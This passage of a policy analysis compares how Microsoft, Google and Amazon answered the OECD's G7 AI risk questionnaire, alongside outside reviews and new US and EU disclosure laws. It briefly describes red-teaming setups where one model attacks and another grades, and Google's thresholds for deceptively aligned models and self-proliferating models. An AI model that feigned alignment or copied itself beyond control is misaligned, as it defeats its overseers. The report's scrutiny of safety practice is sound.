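Microsoft can release a model it rates as low or medium risk, with appropriate safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and more safety and security measures before release. Microsoft says that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until its methods improve.

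This promise to pause is the firmest commitment in the three reports. Microsoft made it in the form itself, so a later edit to the company's website cannot change it. But Microsoft does not explain what separates medium from high risk, how much help counts as "significant", or who decides that a risk is beyond its control.

The rest of 1a concerns uses of AI. "Restricted" uses are subject to specific limits. "Sensitive" uses could seriously affect people's opportunities, safety or rights, and staff must report them to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. "Unsupported" uses are those that Microsoft did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. These categories are useful to a company that puts models into many different products, and more relevant to most customers than the thresholds for weapons.

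In response to question 1c, on testing, Microsoft describes manual red-teaming, automated red-teaming that builds on the attacks human testers write, and automated measurement of risks. Product teams usually test their own work, but if Microsoft designates a model or product as high risk, its AI Red Team tests it instead. The AI Red Team was founded in 2018 and is independent of the product teams.

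Microsoft explains the automated measurement in 1b. One AI model plays a hostile user and converses with the system being tested, and another grades the conversations using instructions from human experts. Microsoft then compares the grades with those of human reviewers and adjusts the instructions. This is enough for a technically skilled customer to try something similar, and Microsoft has released one of its red-teaming tools, PyRIT, for anyone to use. Microsoft does not say what grade would block a product's release.

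Microsoft's answer to 2g.ii, on protecting model weights, is the fullest of the three. The company encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and applies stricter controls to highly capable models. It gives staff access only when they need it, and keeps its software development systems separate from those that serve customers. A dedicated team looks for insider threats, and Microsoft's red teams assume in every exercise that the attacker already has inside access. Like OpenAI, Microsoft does not say how many people can access the weights.

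Microsoft's report is often unclear about whose models it is describing. Microsoft writes as both developer and deployer, sometimes within a single answer. The only general-purpose models of its own that it names are the small models in the Phi series, while some of its best-known products run on OpenAI's models. Copilot Voice, for example, uses GPT-4o. Microsoft also calls DALL·E "our flagship generative AI image generator", although OpenAI developed it. Microsoft does not name any model it has assessed under the Frontier Governance Framework, so it is unclear whether the promise to pause covers OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products.

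Repetition also accounts for some of the 60 pages. Question 2b asks how test results lead to action. Microsoft repeats passages from its answer to 1b about how it measures risk, and says little about what it does next. Much of 6c repeats 6a, including a reference to a summary of research "below", but no summary follows in 6c. In 1b, Microsoft refers readers to "Section 5D", which does not exist in the OECD's form.

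Microsoft probably took these passages from a draft of its annual report. In answer 3a, Microsoft says the second edition will come out the following month, and the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) is that edition. Reusing text is sensible, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have edited it to fit the questions.

The vaguest answer is 3b, on how Microsoft shares the results of its risk evaluations. Its first sentence has no main verb. Microsoft then refers readers back to 3a and says it wants its practices to meet the highest standards of transparency. Answer 3a is much better, because it says that Microsoft has published 40 "Transparency Notes" since 2019, each setting out a cloud service's capabilities, limits and intended uses. Customers can compare these notes with the product.

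### Google

Google's report covers the whole company and is organised around "frontier models and applications". Its answer to 1a starts with a general list of risks to safety, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, then introduces the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google acts. There is one set of levels for misuse and another for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while working against them.

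Google does not list the levels in its report or say which kinds of misuse they cover. It also never mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons there, although they are the first item on the G7's list of risks. A reader would have to open the framework to find out how Google deals with this risk.

Google's report explains the timing of its tests better than Microsoft's and Amazon's do. According to answer 1b, Google runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. A model that reaches this threshold may reach a critical level before the next round of tests, a problem the other two reports do not explain. When progress speeds up and the safety margin becomes too small, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. It also gives models extra software during the tests, so that the results reflect what people could later build with them. Google does not disclose how often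 it runs the tests or how large the margin is.

In 1c Google names four risks it tests for in frontier models: self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive cybersecurity, harm to children and persuasion. It has one red team that imitates real attackers and another that looks for harmful content before a product launch. Outsiders take part through research grants, rewards for reporting flaws and hacking events such as DEF CON.

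Google says the results of tests on its applications help to "inform launch decisions". In 4a, it says the decisions of the Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, "inform releases", so it is unclear whether the council can block a model.

Google's answer to 2g.ii is weaker than Microsoft's. It describes security at Google in general and does not mention model weights or say who may access them, although Google mentions measures against their theft elsewhere. Google says it develops, trains and stores its frontier models on its own infrastructure, with central security teams, round-the-clock monitoring and a team for insider threats. It also claims to have been the first company to introduce "zero-trust" architecture, in which a network does not trust users or devices just because they are already inside it.

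These are the most specific facts in the report that bear on safety:

- **Outside testing (1f).** Independent groups, including a government body, designed their own tests of Gemini 1.5. Some worked on them full time and others for one or two days a week.
- **Certification (4h).** Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the Gemini app have certificates under the standard ISO/IEC 42001.
- **Rewards for reporting flaws (1e).** Google has run its programme since November 2010 and recently clarified that it covers AI products.

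Customers can ask to see the certificates. The outside testing is more relevant to frontier risks, but Google does not name the groups that did it, say what they tested for or report what they found.

The vaguest answer is again to a question about how a company acts on test results. For 2b, Google writes that it tests "at every layer of the stack" and combines the best of AI with world-class experts, then repeats two sentences about red-teaming from its answer to 1c. It does not describe anything it did, or would do, in response to a result.

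In 3a Google tells the OECD that its model cards and technical reports contain the results of its safety tests, and that it publishes them "regularly". Earlier that month, on 9 April 2025, Fortune (2025) had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, apparently breaking promises Google had made to the US government and under the G7's code. Google published one three weeks after it had made the model available as a preview. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported on 17 April that an expert on AI governance had called the card "meager".

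Google's report to the OECD is dated the next day and does not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro. The OECD asked how a company's documentation reflects significant new releases, and Google answered by describing its annual progress report. Perhaps Google thought that a preview did not yet need a model card. If so, it should have said so in this answer, because a reader would otherwise assume that the card comes out with the model.

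In its one-sentence answer to question 3d, on training data, Google says that the information is in the model cards and technical reports. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, casts some doubt on this. The researchers gave Google 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. Google had told them that it used "most of these industry methods" and listed broad types of material, such as public web pages, code and images. In its OECD report, Google cites its participation in Stanford's transparency index as an example of sharing information. Taking part shows some openness, but the score shows that Google withheld an important part of what the researchers asked for.

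### Amazon

Amazon (2025) defines the scope of its report most clearly. In its first answer, Amazon says that it both develops and deploys AI and that the report focuses on its Nova models, so customers know which models most of the safety answers describe. This narrow scope leaves a large gap, because Amazon also sells other companies' models through the same cloud service, Bedrock, and does not explain how it checks them.

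Amazon's answer to 1a is short. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Amazon puts safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches one. The answer does not describe the thresholds or name their categories. Amazon first lists all three categories in 2h: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. Amazon refers readers to the framework in at least 11 answers, so the report is hard to use without it.

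For 1c, Amazon lists automated tests, red-teaming by experts and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. It hires specialised firms and academics to test whether its models help with weapons. It says it improves the model or the tests after each round and then repeats them. As with Microsoft, some of the text seems to come from elsewhere, since Amazon's report to the OECD contains the phrase "in this service card". Service cards are Amazon's public descriptions of individual AI services.

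Amazon does not really answer question 2g.ii. Its reply to all five parts of 2g is a sentence praising its security and a reference to two sections of the framework, with no mention of model weights. This is disappointing from a company that sells secure computing, though Anthropic took the same approach.

The most useful detail in Amazon's report is in its answer to question 2h. Before releasing Nova Premier, Amazon had the outside firm Nemesys Insights assess the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and had METR assess its ability to automate AI research. Amazon cites an evaluation report that readers can look up, but does not include the findings in its answer. It says only that such assessments help its models stay within its safety thresholds.

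Amazon's contract terms are also unusually specific. The company protects customers, without a financial limit, against claims that the output of a generally available Nova model infringes intellectual property, and it cites the relevant section of its service terms. It also says that it does not train the Bedrock models on customers' Bedrock prompts or the models' replies. Microsoft offers commercial customers similar protection against copyright claims if they have used the safeguards built into its products. Customers can enforce a contract, so these statements are more useful to them than most of what the companies write about responsible AI.

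Amazon gives many figures in other parts of the report, but few concern safety. It says a new liquid cooling system uses up to 46 percent less mechanical energy at peak times, and it twice compares the efficiency of its data centres with the industry average. It gives no figures for how many people tested Nova Premier, how long they had or how often the model refused dangerous requests.

The vaguest answer is Amazon's response to question 4h, on whether it uses international standards to manage AI risk. Amazon says it does, "as helpful", but names none. Google and Microsoft both name ISO/IEC 42001 in their answers and list certified products.

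In answer 4c, Amazon says it gives business customers more detailed information on risk management through direct communication and support channels. This is more troubling, because a paying customer can learn things that a researcher or a foreign regulator cannot learn from the public report. There may be good reasons for the practice, such as confidentiality.

Amazon's was the only first-round report from an American frontier developer written after the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute. It lists both the renamed centre and the old institute's consortium among Amazon's partners. It also describes a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that Amazon funded with the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. The OECD's form still covered fairness, though the corresponding list in version 2.0 omits the word. This is slight evidence that Amazon kept writing about fairness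 because of the form after priorities in Washington had changed, but Amazon also had its own reasons to mention a programme that makes the company look good.

### Whether a longer report is more informative

In question 4b, the OECD asks whether and how relevant staff are trained in governance and risk management. Microsoft answers in well over 2,000 words, and Google in two sentences.

| What a reader might check | Microsoft | Google |
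|---|---|---|
| Who receives training | All employees, with further training for responsible AI specialists | "Our teams" |
| What they learn | Company ethics, including responsible AI; for specialists, also new policies, risk measurement and AI security | Safety and security practices, the company's AI principles and responsible AI practices |
| How many have completed it | 99 percent of employees by 22 January 2025, for the ethics course | No figure |
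| How many people work on responsible AI | More than 540, over half of them full time | No figure |
| How many sensitive cases staff raised | 396 in 2024, of which 77 percent involved generative AI | No figure |
| Examples | A tool for radiologists and Copilot Voice | None |

A regulator with the power to demand records could check Microsoft's figures against its staff training records and case files. A customer has less access, but Microsoft offers the Transparency Note for the radiology tool to existing customers and, on request, to prospective ones. A regulator could ask Google for course materials and attendance records, but would have no published figure to compare them with. Google's answer would be true whether nearly all of its engineers had taken the training or only half.

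Microsoft's longer answer is more informative, though less than its figures make it seem. The 99 percent refers to a general ethics course for the whole workforce. It does not show how many of the people who build and test models have been trained to manage the models' risks, which is closer to what the OECD asked. Microsoft also does not say how many of the 396 cases led it to change or reject a project. To its credit, it warns that a rising number of cases is not in itself a sign of success.

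The radiology example takes up much of the answer. The tool drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. During the review, the product team identified mismatches between drafts and findings as a key risk and developed a way to measure them. Over 100 radiologists tried the tool on 40,000 reports in a private trial. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits.

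Microsoft's example is a good account of how an internal review works, and it is more informative than a list of principles. But the acceptance rates do not show that the drafts were accurate, because a busy radiologist may approve a draft that contains a mistake. Microsoft measured the errors but does not report how common they were. The example also appears under staff training, where someone who wants to know how Microsoft reviews medical AI is unlikely to look.

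Some short answers are more useful than long ones. Microsoft answers question 2c, on secure testing, in two sentences. Its AI Red Team uses a secure virtual machine "whenever possible" and stores results where staff need a separate permission for every operation. Microsoft thus openly acknowledges that it may not always use the virtual machine, and an auditor could check the permissions. On outside testing, the subject of question 1f, Google gives a more concrete answer than Microsoft, which says it uses qualified experts but does not name a model they tested. Amazon names both the model and the testers in a single sentence.

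None of the three companies answers question 2b well. Each describes testing somewhere in its report, but none gives an example of a frontier model that it delayed, restricted or abandoned because of a test result. The most relevant passage is a single sentence in Microsoft's 60-page report, its promise in 1a to pause.

### Microsoft's reasons for supporting the framework

Of the three companies, Microsoft explains most fully why it takes part. In 1a it says it is fulfilling its voluntary commitment to report. It also says that the many existing AI frameworks overlap on topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and governance, and that the OECD's form lets it describe its practices in one place. In 4h it argues that people will adopt AI widely only if they trust the technology and the organisations that use it, and that voluntary reporting can help align expectations across countries.

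Microsoft's stated reasons fit its commercial interests, because a firm that sells the same services in dozens of countries saves money if governments ask similar questions. Readers also benefit when companies answer the same questions. But a common form is only as demanding as its questions, which Microsoft helped to write. It was on the task force for version 1, and IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft says it also worked in the informal OECD-led group that developed version 2.0. Microsoft presented this work as a way to make reports easier to compare across organisations and jurisdictions.

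According to the same article, Microsoft considers the lack of consistent measurement a major gap, because nobody can properly assess progress if each organisation measures it differently. The first-round reports support this. Microsoft rates models from low to critical, Google and Amazon each use their own thresholds, and readers cannot convert one company's scale into another's.

### The second round

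Of the three companies, Microsoft has reported again and Google almost certainly has too, but searches did not find the text of either second report. The two companies' other publications from 2026 give some idea of what the second reports could have added.

Google (2026) says in its progress report that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews new models and "approves model releases". This identifies who approves a release much more clearly than the 2025 answer, which described a council whose decisions "inform" releases. Google could have repeated the statement in its answer to question 2A of version 2.0 and added what evidence the forum needs.

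Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has more on outside testing. It announces an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, whereas in 2025 the company mostly wrote about experts it did not name. If Microsoft selected more than one role on the new form, readers would still need its written answers to learn which safeguards apply to its own models and which to OpenAI's.

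## How informative the reports are when read together

Read together, the companies' reports show fairly well what kinds of precaution developers claim to take, but they are little help in judging which developer takes more care. The OECD, which runs the questionnaire, catalogued many practices in the first round. Reviewers from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, who read nearly the same reports and asked what an outsider could do with them, were less impressed. In the second round the OECD could count some practices for the first time, but it still relied on the companies' own accounts of them.

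### The OECD's reading of the first 20 reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks*, its analysis of the first 20 reports. According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary on the OECD's website, companies evaluate risk in very different ways. Some study effects on society as a whole, and others check a single application. Many use red-teaming or have AI tools test other AI systems. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The larger technology firms have more advanced methods.

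The finding on thresholds fits the American frontier developers, but it does not show how much their answers differ in detail. Microsoft described three dangerous capabilities in its answer and Google did not list any of its levels, yet both count as companies with thresholds.

The OECD found that companies were fitting AI governance into their existing corporate structures, with dedicated teams, special committees, board oversight and plans for handling incidents. It also found more willingness to share lessons from failures. Several of these findings describe trends, such as governance efforts that "are expanding" and investment in safety research that "is growing". But all 20 reports came from the first round, so the OECD had no earlier reports to compare them with and presumably relied on the companies' own accounts of these trends.

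The findings on content provenance (showing where a text, image or video came from and whether AI made it) are less flattering and more useful. Most organisations tell users in their policies or on screen that they are dealing with AI. Far fewer use technical tools such as watermarks, cryptographic signatures or content credentials (records of origin attached to a file), and those trying them out were mainly large firms. The G7 had asked for such tools, "where technically feasible", in Action 7 of the code about 18 months before the first reports came out. The OECD's earlier review of 19 reports also found that companies, especially those that sell to other businesses, were inconsistent in what they disclosed about training data.

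The summary mostly uses words like "many" and "most" without giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether "many" means eight organisations or 18. It also presents organisations' claims as facts. For example, it states that they "implement multi-layered strategies" against risk, but this is based on their own answers to a form, and the OECD does not check the substance of those answers.

The OECD also has an interest in the result, since it needs companies to keep volunteering. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more secure, and quoted a Microsoft policy director on the value of the framework. The summary on its website calls the framework a "quiet but significant revolution" and invites other companies to join those that have reported. It also says that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception",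 but its evidence is 20 organisations that volunteered to report.

None of this makes the findings wrong, and the OECD did publish unwelcome ones, including that the reports are sometimes hard to compare. But its analysis is most useful as a catalogue of practices. It is also slightly less complete than the OECD now suggests. *Inside AI risk management* describes the analysis as covering the 25 reports published in 2025, but five of those, including Amazon's, arrived too late to be included.

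### An outside reading of 24 reports

For their January 2026 study, Bogen and colleagues used the 24 reports available by late November 2025, a survey with 110 responses, and interviews with civil society groups, staff of major developers and deployers, and people who had helped design the framework. Unlike earlier researchers, they also sought out people who had not reported or barely knew the framework.

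The study's strongest part is its analysis of the reports. Its survey is weaker because Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. People recruited through AI networks should, if anything, know the framework better than most, so the reports probably have few readers.

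The study has ties to the companies too. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. The acknowledgments also list Amanda Craig, presumably the Microsoft director whom the OECD quoted, among those who gave feedback. Brookings discloses all of this, and the findings are unflattering to large developers.

The reports range from 9 to 60 pages, and half have 17 pages or fewer. The page counts in Bogen and colleagues' appendix add up to 500, of which the five American frontier developers wrote 151. All nine Japanese reports are between 10 and 18 pages long, perhaps because many of those companies found it difficult to write in English. Anthropic's report is 10 pages long, the same length as that of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese firm, and only a tiny German consultancy wrote a shorter one.

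Organisations also differed in what they described. Thirteen wrote about company-wide practice, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest combined the two or did something else. These choices make comparison difficult even when the answers are good. If one company says that it red-teams its models and another describes the red-teaming of a single product, the second looks more thorough, perhaps only because it chose a narrower subject.

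About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to outside pages, and about a third sent readers back to earlier answers in the same report. Bogen and colleagues distinguish links that add detail to an answer from links that replace it. Larger firms have more published material to point to and used more links, while smaller organisations more often answered directly.

Even the direct answers tended to be general. On privacy, for example, companies said they had policies but rarely explained how they obscure personal details in training data, or how they stop a model from revealing what users have typed into it. The reviewers partly blame the wording of the questions.

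Two of their criticisms matter most for judging safety. Companies described red-teaming and safety tests but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would show whether the tests worked. Most also did not separate measures already in use from those they were planning or trying out.

Both criticisms apply to the American frontier developers. OpenAI gave the number of outside people who tested GPT-4o, and Microsoft gave the share of staff who had completed an ethics course, but these figures measure effort. None of the five companies used the form to report a model's score on a test for dangerous capabilities. As for plans, OpenAI listed six security measures without claiming that all were in place, but it said it was still reviewing the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. That statement is more useful than the list because it makes clear what the company has yet to finish.

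Bogen and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions about whether the company explains how it ranks risks, whether its safety teams are independent of its product teams, who has the authority to decide in a high-risk case, and whether the board has a role. The five companies could have answered most of these in a sentence or two. Microsoft did say that its AI Red Team is independent of the product teams. OpenAI and Google each described a group of senior reviewers, but neither made clear whether its group can stop a release.

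### Whether the most scrutinised developers write less

In the Brookings study, Bogen and colleagues write that companies that face intense public scrutiny and have the staff to answer in detail "may paradoxically provide less granular information" when a form leaves room for interpretation. These companies can direct readers to the safety policies, system cards and web pages they already publish and control. Bogen and colleagues think that competition and exposure to regulation probably influence how developers of foundation models answer.

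They do not name the companies they have in mind or measure scrutiny, so they are only suggesting a pattern. They describe two versions of it. Some developers wrote long accounts of their governance but relied on their own published documents and stayed vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that were mostly links.

Anthropic clearly fits the second description. In 33 of its 39 answers it only referred the reader elsewhere, compared with eight of Amazon's, four of OpenAI's, three of Google's and two of Microsoft's. (OpenAI's four pointed to other answers in the same report.) But among the other four companies, how often a company did this doesn't match how closely the public watches it. OpenAI is probably the most closely watched AI company, and it wrote out 35 answers. Amazon attracts much less attention as a developer of frontier models, yet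 it answered by reference more often than OpenAI, Google or Microsoft.

The claim is stronger when judged by how precise the reports are on the most sensitive subject. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all gave less exact information in their answers to question 1a, on types of risk, than in their own documents. Microsoft's answer came closest to explaining the company's policy.

The reviewers were right that well-resourced developers often keep the important details in documents they control. The five reports give less support to the idea that scrutiny is the cause. Amazon and Google have different profiles, yet both mentioned thresholds without describing them. A simpler explanation for both is that companies see little reason to copy a long safety policy they have already published into a form. They may also be cautious, since critics can later quote a precise statement on the OECD's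 website. Five reports are too few to tell these motives apart.

Whether a company is cautious or merely saving effort, the OECD would get a better answer by asking directly what the threshold is and what happens when a model reaches it. Version 2.0 comes much closer to doing this.

### What the second round lets readers count

Because the reports now use tick-boxes, the OECD can give numbers where it previously wrote "many" or "most". It has published two posts on the 31 reports from June to September 2026, a general one on 23 November and one on AI agents on 1 December.

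In their post on agents, Russo and Choi found that 20 of the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents report specific practices for identifying the risks. Sixteen describe how they account for agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime. Only eight, or 31 percent, describe assessing the whole system in which an agent works: its tools, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the tasks it supports.

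The drop from 20 to eight is the most informative result from either round. An agent's danger depends heavily on what it can access. A model that drafts emails for a person to read can do limited harm, but the same model can do much more if it has a company's customer records and permission to send messages by itself. A company that tests only the model would miss this difference. Assessing the whole system does not seem to require great resources. Russo and Choi quote a micro-enterprise that checks which tools each system can reach and "what it could do without human action".

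Each of the 26 organisations counts once in these figures, although they range from firms with a few internal research agents to firms with agent features in thousands of product releases. The totals also do not show whether Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI are among the eight, which would be more useful than the percentage for understanding how American frontier developers behave. Some companies may assess whole systems without having reported it, so more than eight may follow the practice.

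Tick boxes make the companies' reports easier to compare than they were in version 1. Every company sees the same wording, so two companies that tick the same box are at least referring to the same thing. If the OECD keeps the wording, anyone can check next year whether a company has ticked more or fewer boxes.

A ticked box doesn't show how widely a company applies a practice or how well the practice works. Suppose two companies tick the box for human approval of an agent's actions. One may require approval for every payment and message, and the other only before the agent deletes a database. Their answers would look identical, and nobody checks that either company has the control.

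Outside checks would help more than adding boxes to the reporting form. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies show which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then give those parts more weight. The OECD would not have to audit anyone, and large companies already pay for security audits.

### A complete report that names no risk

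Even on the new form, a company could describe its process for managing risk "without naming any of the AI risks it faces", as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?*. They credit version 2.0 with clearer questions, response options that mention particular dangers, and an invitation to describe intolerable risks. But the OECD does not ask companies to list the risks they face or to match each precaution to the risk it addresses.

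None of the six answers that Anthropic wrote out in its 2025 report named a specific danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, though the linked pages did. A company with no such pages could have submitted much the same answers.

The point about the OECD's form is a small part of Saeri and colleagues' study of what 200 of the world's largest listed companies say publicly about AI risk. The researchers took the 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900, and gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to code relevant passages against a list of 24 risks, and people reviewed every classification. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the sample because they were not listed companies.

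Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. The 13 that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged more, averaging about eight of the 24 risks, but they favoured familiar ones. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, while only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the aims of its designers or users. Experts surveyed by the researchers ranked AI acquiring dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks, but only four of the 100 companies acknowledged that this might happen.

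Against that background, the frontier developers' reports to the OECD look better than they do on their own. Microsoft and Amazon both named weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research in the form, and Google named models that spread copies of themselves. Of the 100 largest companies, 35 acknowledged the dangers of weapons and cyberattacks, but only four acknowledged the group of dangerous capabilities that includes automated AI research and self-copying models. The frontier developers' answers are probably due more to their own frontier safety frameworks, from which they took the categories, than to version 1, which did not mention these dangers by name.

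The study also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure to reduce AI risk, but they rarely gave enough detail to link it to a particular risk. If a company reports that it uses red-teaming, readers need to know what the testers were looking for, because a team that spent a month trying to make a chatbot produce insults would not learn whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

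Saeri and colleagues suggest borrowing from ISO/IEC 42001, under which an organisation lists every control in the standard and justifies including or excluding it. The OECD could apply this approach to the seven kinds of risk in Action 1 of the code. A model developer would state whether each risk applies and what it is doing about that risk, or why it is doing nothing. This would add little work for a company that already has a frontier safety framework. Companies would also find it hard to object on security grounds because, as the researchers note, they can acknowledge a weakness without describing their defences.

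### What defenders of the framework can say

Supporters have reasonable replies to these criticisms, but the replies are more convincing when applied to the framework as a whole than to frontier developers.

One argument for loose questions is that they bring in more organisations. Version 1 attracted telephone companies, consultancies and a school, and a stricter form might have put many of them off. Bogen and colleagues accept that flexibility let very different organisations take part meaningfully, though it may also have deterred some.

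The second round suggests that a more structured form does not have to reduce the number of reports. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had 35 reports under version 2.0, ten more than in the whole first round. The new form may not have caused the increase, since other things had also changed, including a large recruitment effort in France. The additional reports are also of little help to a reader who wants to know about the most powerful models, because they came from other kinds of organisation and Amazon had not taken part again.

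The OECD could accept reports from many kinds of organisation and still allow less latitude in what they answer. Bogen and colleagues propose a lighter form for small organisations, so that the OECD does not have to lower its expectations of everyone else. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a few common risks, plus others that depend on their industry and their role in AI. Under either plan, a school could continue to report in general terms, while OpenAI would have to explain its thresholds.

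Defenders also argue that writing a report improves the company itself, regardless of what outsiders learn from it. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes reporting as a way to build skills and coordination inside organisations as well as a tool for transparency. The OECD's summary and the interviews by Ema and colleagues support this.

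This benefit is probably real, but the evidence comes almost entirely from people who had just done the reporting and had reason to think it worthwhile. It also concerns coordination more than safety. Bogen and colleagues surveyed participants on whether reporting had encouraged changes to internal policy, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the options. They conclude that the process has internal value for companies, but they do not publish the tally. None of the five American companies is known to have changed a safety practice because of the questionnaire. A company that already had a safety policy and staff to maintain it had less to gain than one writing down its rules for the first time.

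The best reply is that comparison takes time. On this view, the early reports give everyone a common vocabulary, which leads to better questions and answers. According to Alliancy, when Yasushi Masaki of the OECD presented version 2.0 in May 2026, he said that companies were increasingly formalising how they manage risk, though the OECD still saw large differences in maturity between them.

Climate reporting offers some support. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies first disclosed their emissions inconsistently, until a task force issued common recommendations in 2017 that later became part of mandatory standards. In Britain, requiring listed companies to report their emissions led them to cut those emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers. Because that reporting was required by law, the result is a good argument for using the OECD's framework as a draft for regulation,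 but a weaker one for expecting voluntary reports to change what companies do.

Comparing reports over time also requires the questions to stay the same. The OECD replaced its form after one round, so for many practices comparable answers begin in 2026. The change was worth making, but another large revision next year would undo much of the benefit. Bogen and colleagues recommend a stable core with separate parts that the OECD can update. They also suggest that companies could report again after a major incident or a big jump in capability instead of on a fixed schedule, which suits frontier developers better than an annual form.

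### Five companies on three questions

The table compares the first-round answers of the American frontier developers on types of risk (1a), testing before release (1c) and the protection of model weights (2g.ii). Microsoft gives the best answers on risk and weights, with OpenAI second on both. The gap is smaller on testing, because Google names the dangers it tests for and Amazon describes studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Anthropic comes last on all three when judged only on what is in the form. None of the five says which test result would stop a release.

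A buyer could use the table to decide what to ask each supplier. It can't show which company has the safest models, and a company with a weak answer may well have strong practices that it describes elsewhere.

| Company | Types of risk (1a) | Testing before release (1c) | Protection of model weights (2g.ii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Says it has critical thresholds and puts safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches one; does not describe them | Automated tests, expert red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do harm; repeats tests after changes | Refers to its safety framework; does not mention weights |
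| Anthropic | Refers to its website, which then had thresholds for weapons and autonomous AI research | Refers to its website, which then listed nine techniques that it "may employ" | Refers to a section of its website that did not then mention weights |
| Google | Says it has critical levels for misuse and for deceptive models; does not list them | Names four dangers it tests for; one red team imitates attackers and another looks for harmful content | Describes company-wide security and its own infrastructure; does not mention weights |
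| Microsoft | Describes three dangerous capabilities; promises to pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Manual and automated red-teaming; an independent team tests high-risk models and products | Encryption, access only when needed, stricter controls for highly capable models and a team for insider threats |
| OpenAI | Gives two levels, High and Critical, and the consequence of each; does not define them | Red-teaming by people and automated systems; gives figures for outside testers of one model, GPT-4o | Access limited by role, secured environments, monitoring and a team for insider threats |

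## What the same companies disclose elsewhere

When the first American frontier developers reported to the OECD in April 2025, neither California nor the European Union yet required them to disclose how they handle severe risks. By October 2026, when the OECD published the second-round reports, California required large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU could fine companies that withheld safety information from its regulators. The questionnaire therefore now adds less to what these companies disclose. OpenAI, at least, has made far more precise statements in its legal documents than in its first OECD report. But the public has learned little more about incidents through the law than through the questionnaire.

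### The laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and later amendments made it similar to SB 53. The EU's AI Act is broader, but part of it covers general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how their developers can comply.

| Regime | Who it applies to | Since | What companies disclose | Penalty |
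|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year | 1 January 2026 | To the public: a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. To the state: critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | 1 January 2027 | To the public: a safety framework. To the state: safety incidents, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
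| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that place such models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | To the public: a summary of training data. To regulators: technical documents on request and, for the riskiest models, serious incidents | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
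| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | July 2025 | To regulators: a safety framework and a report on each of the riskiest models. To the public: summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | None of its own; signing is a way to show compliance with the Act |
| OECD reporting framework | Eligible organisations that volunteer | 7 February 2025 | To the public: answers to the questionnaire | Removal from the OECD's list |

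In California, a large developer has to explain in a framework how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic" risks, and then follow that framework. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does. If a company gives the OECD a false answer, the OECD can only take the company off its list.

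In Europe, much of the information stays with regulators, so outsiders can learn more from the OECD's form there. A signatory of the code sends its full safety framework and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Researchers and customers see only what the company or the Commission decides to publish.

The Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and must show its compliance in some other way, as xAI must on transparency and copyright.

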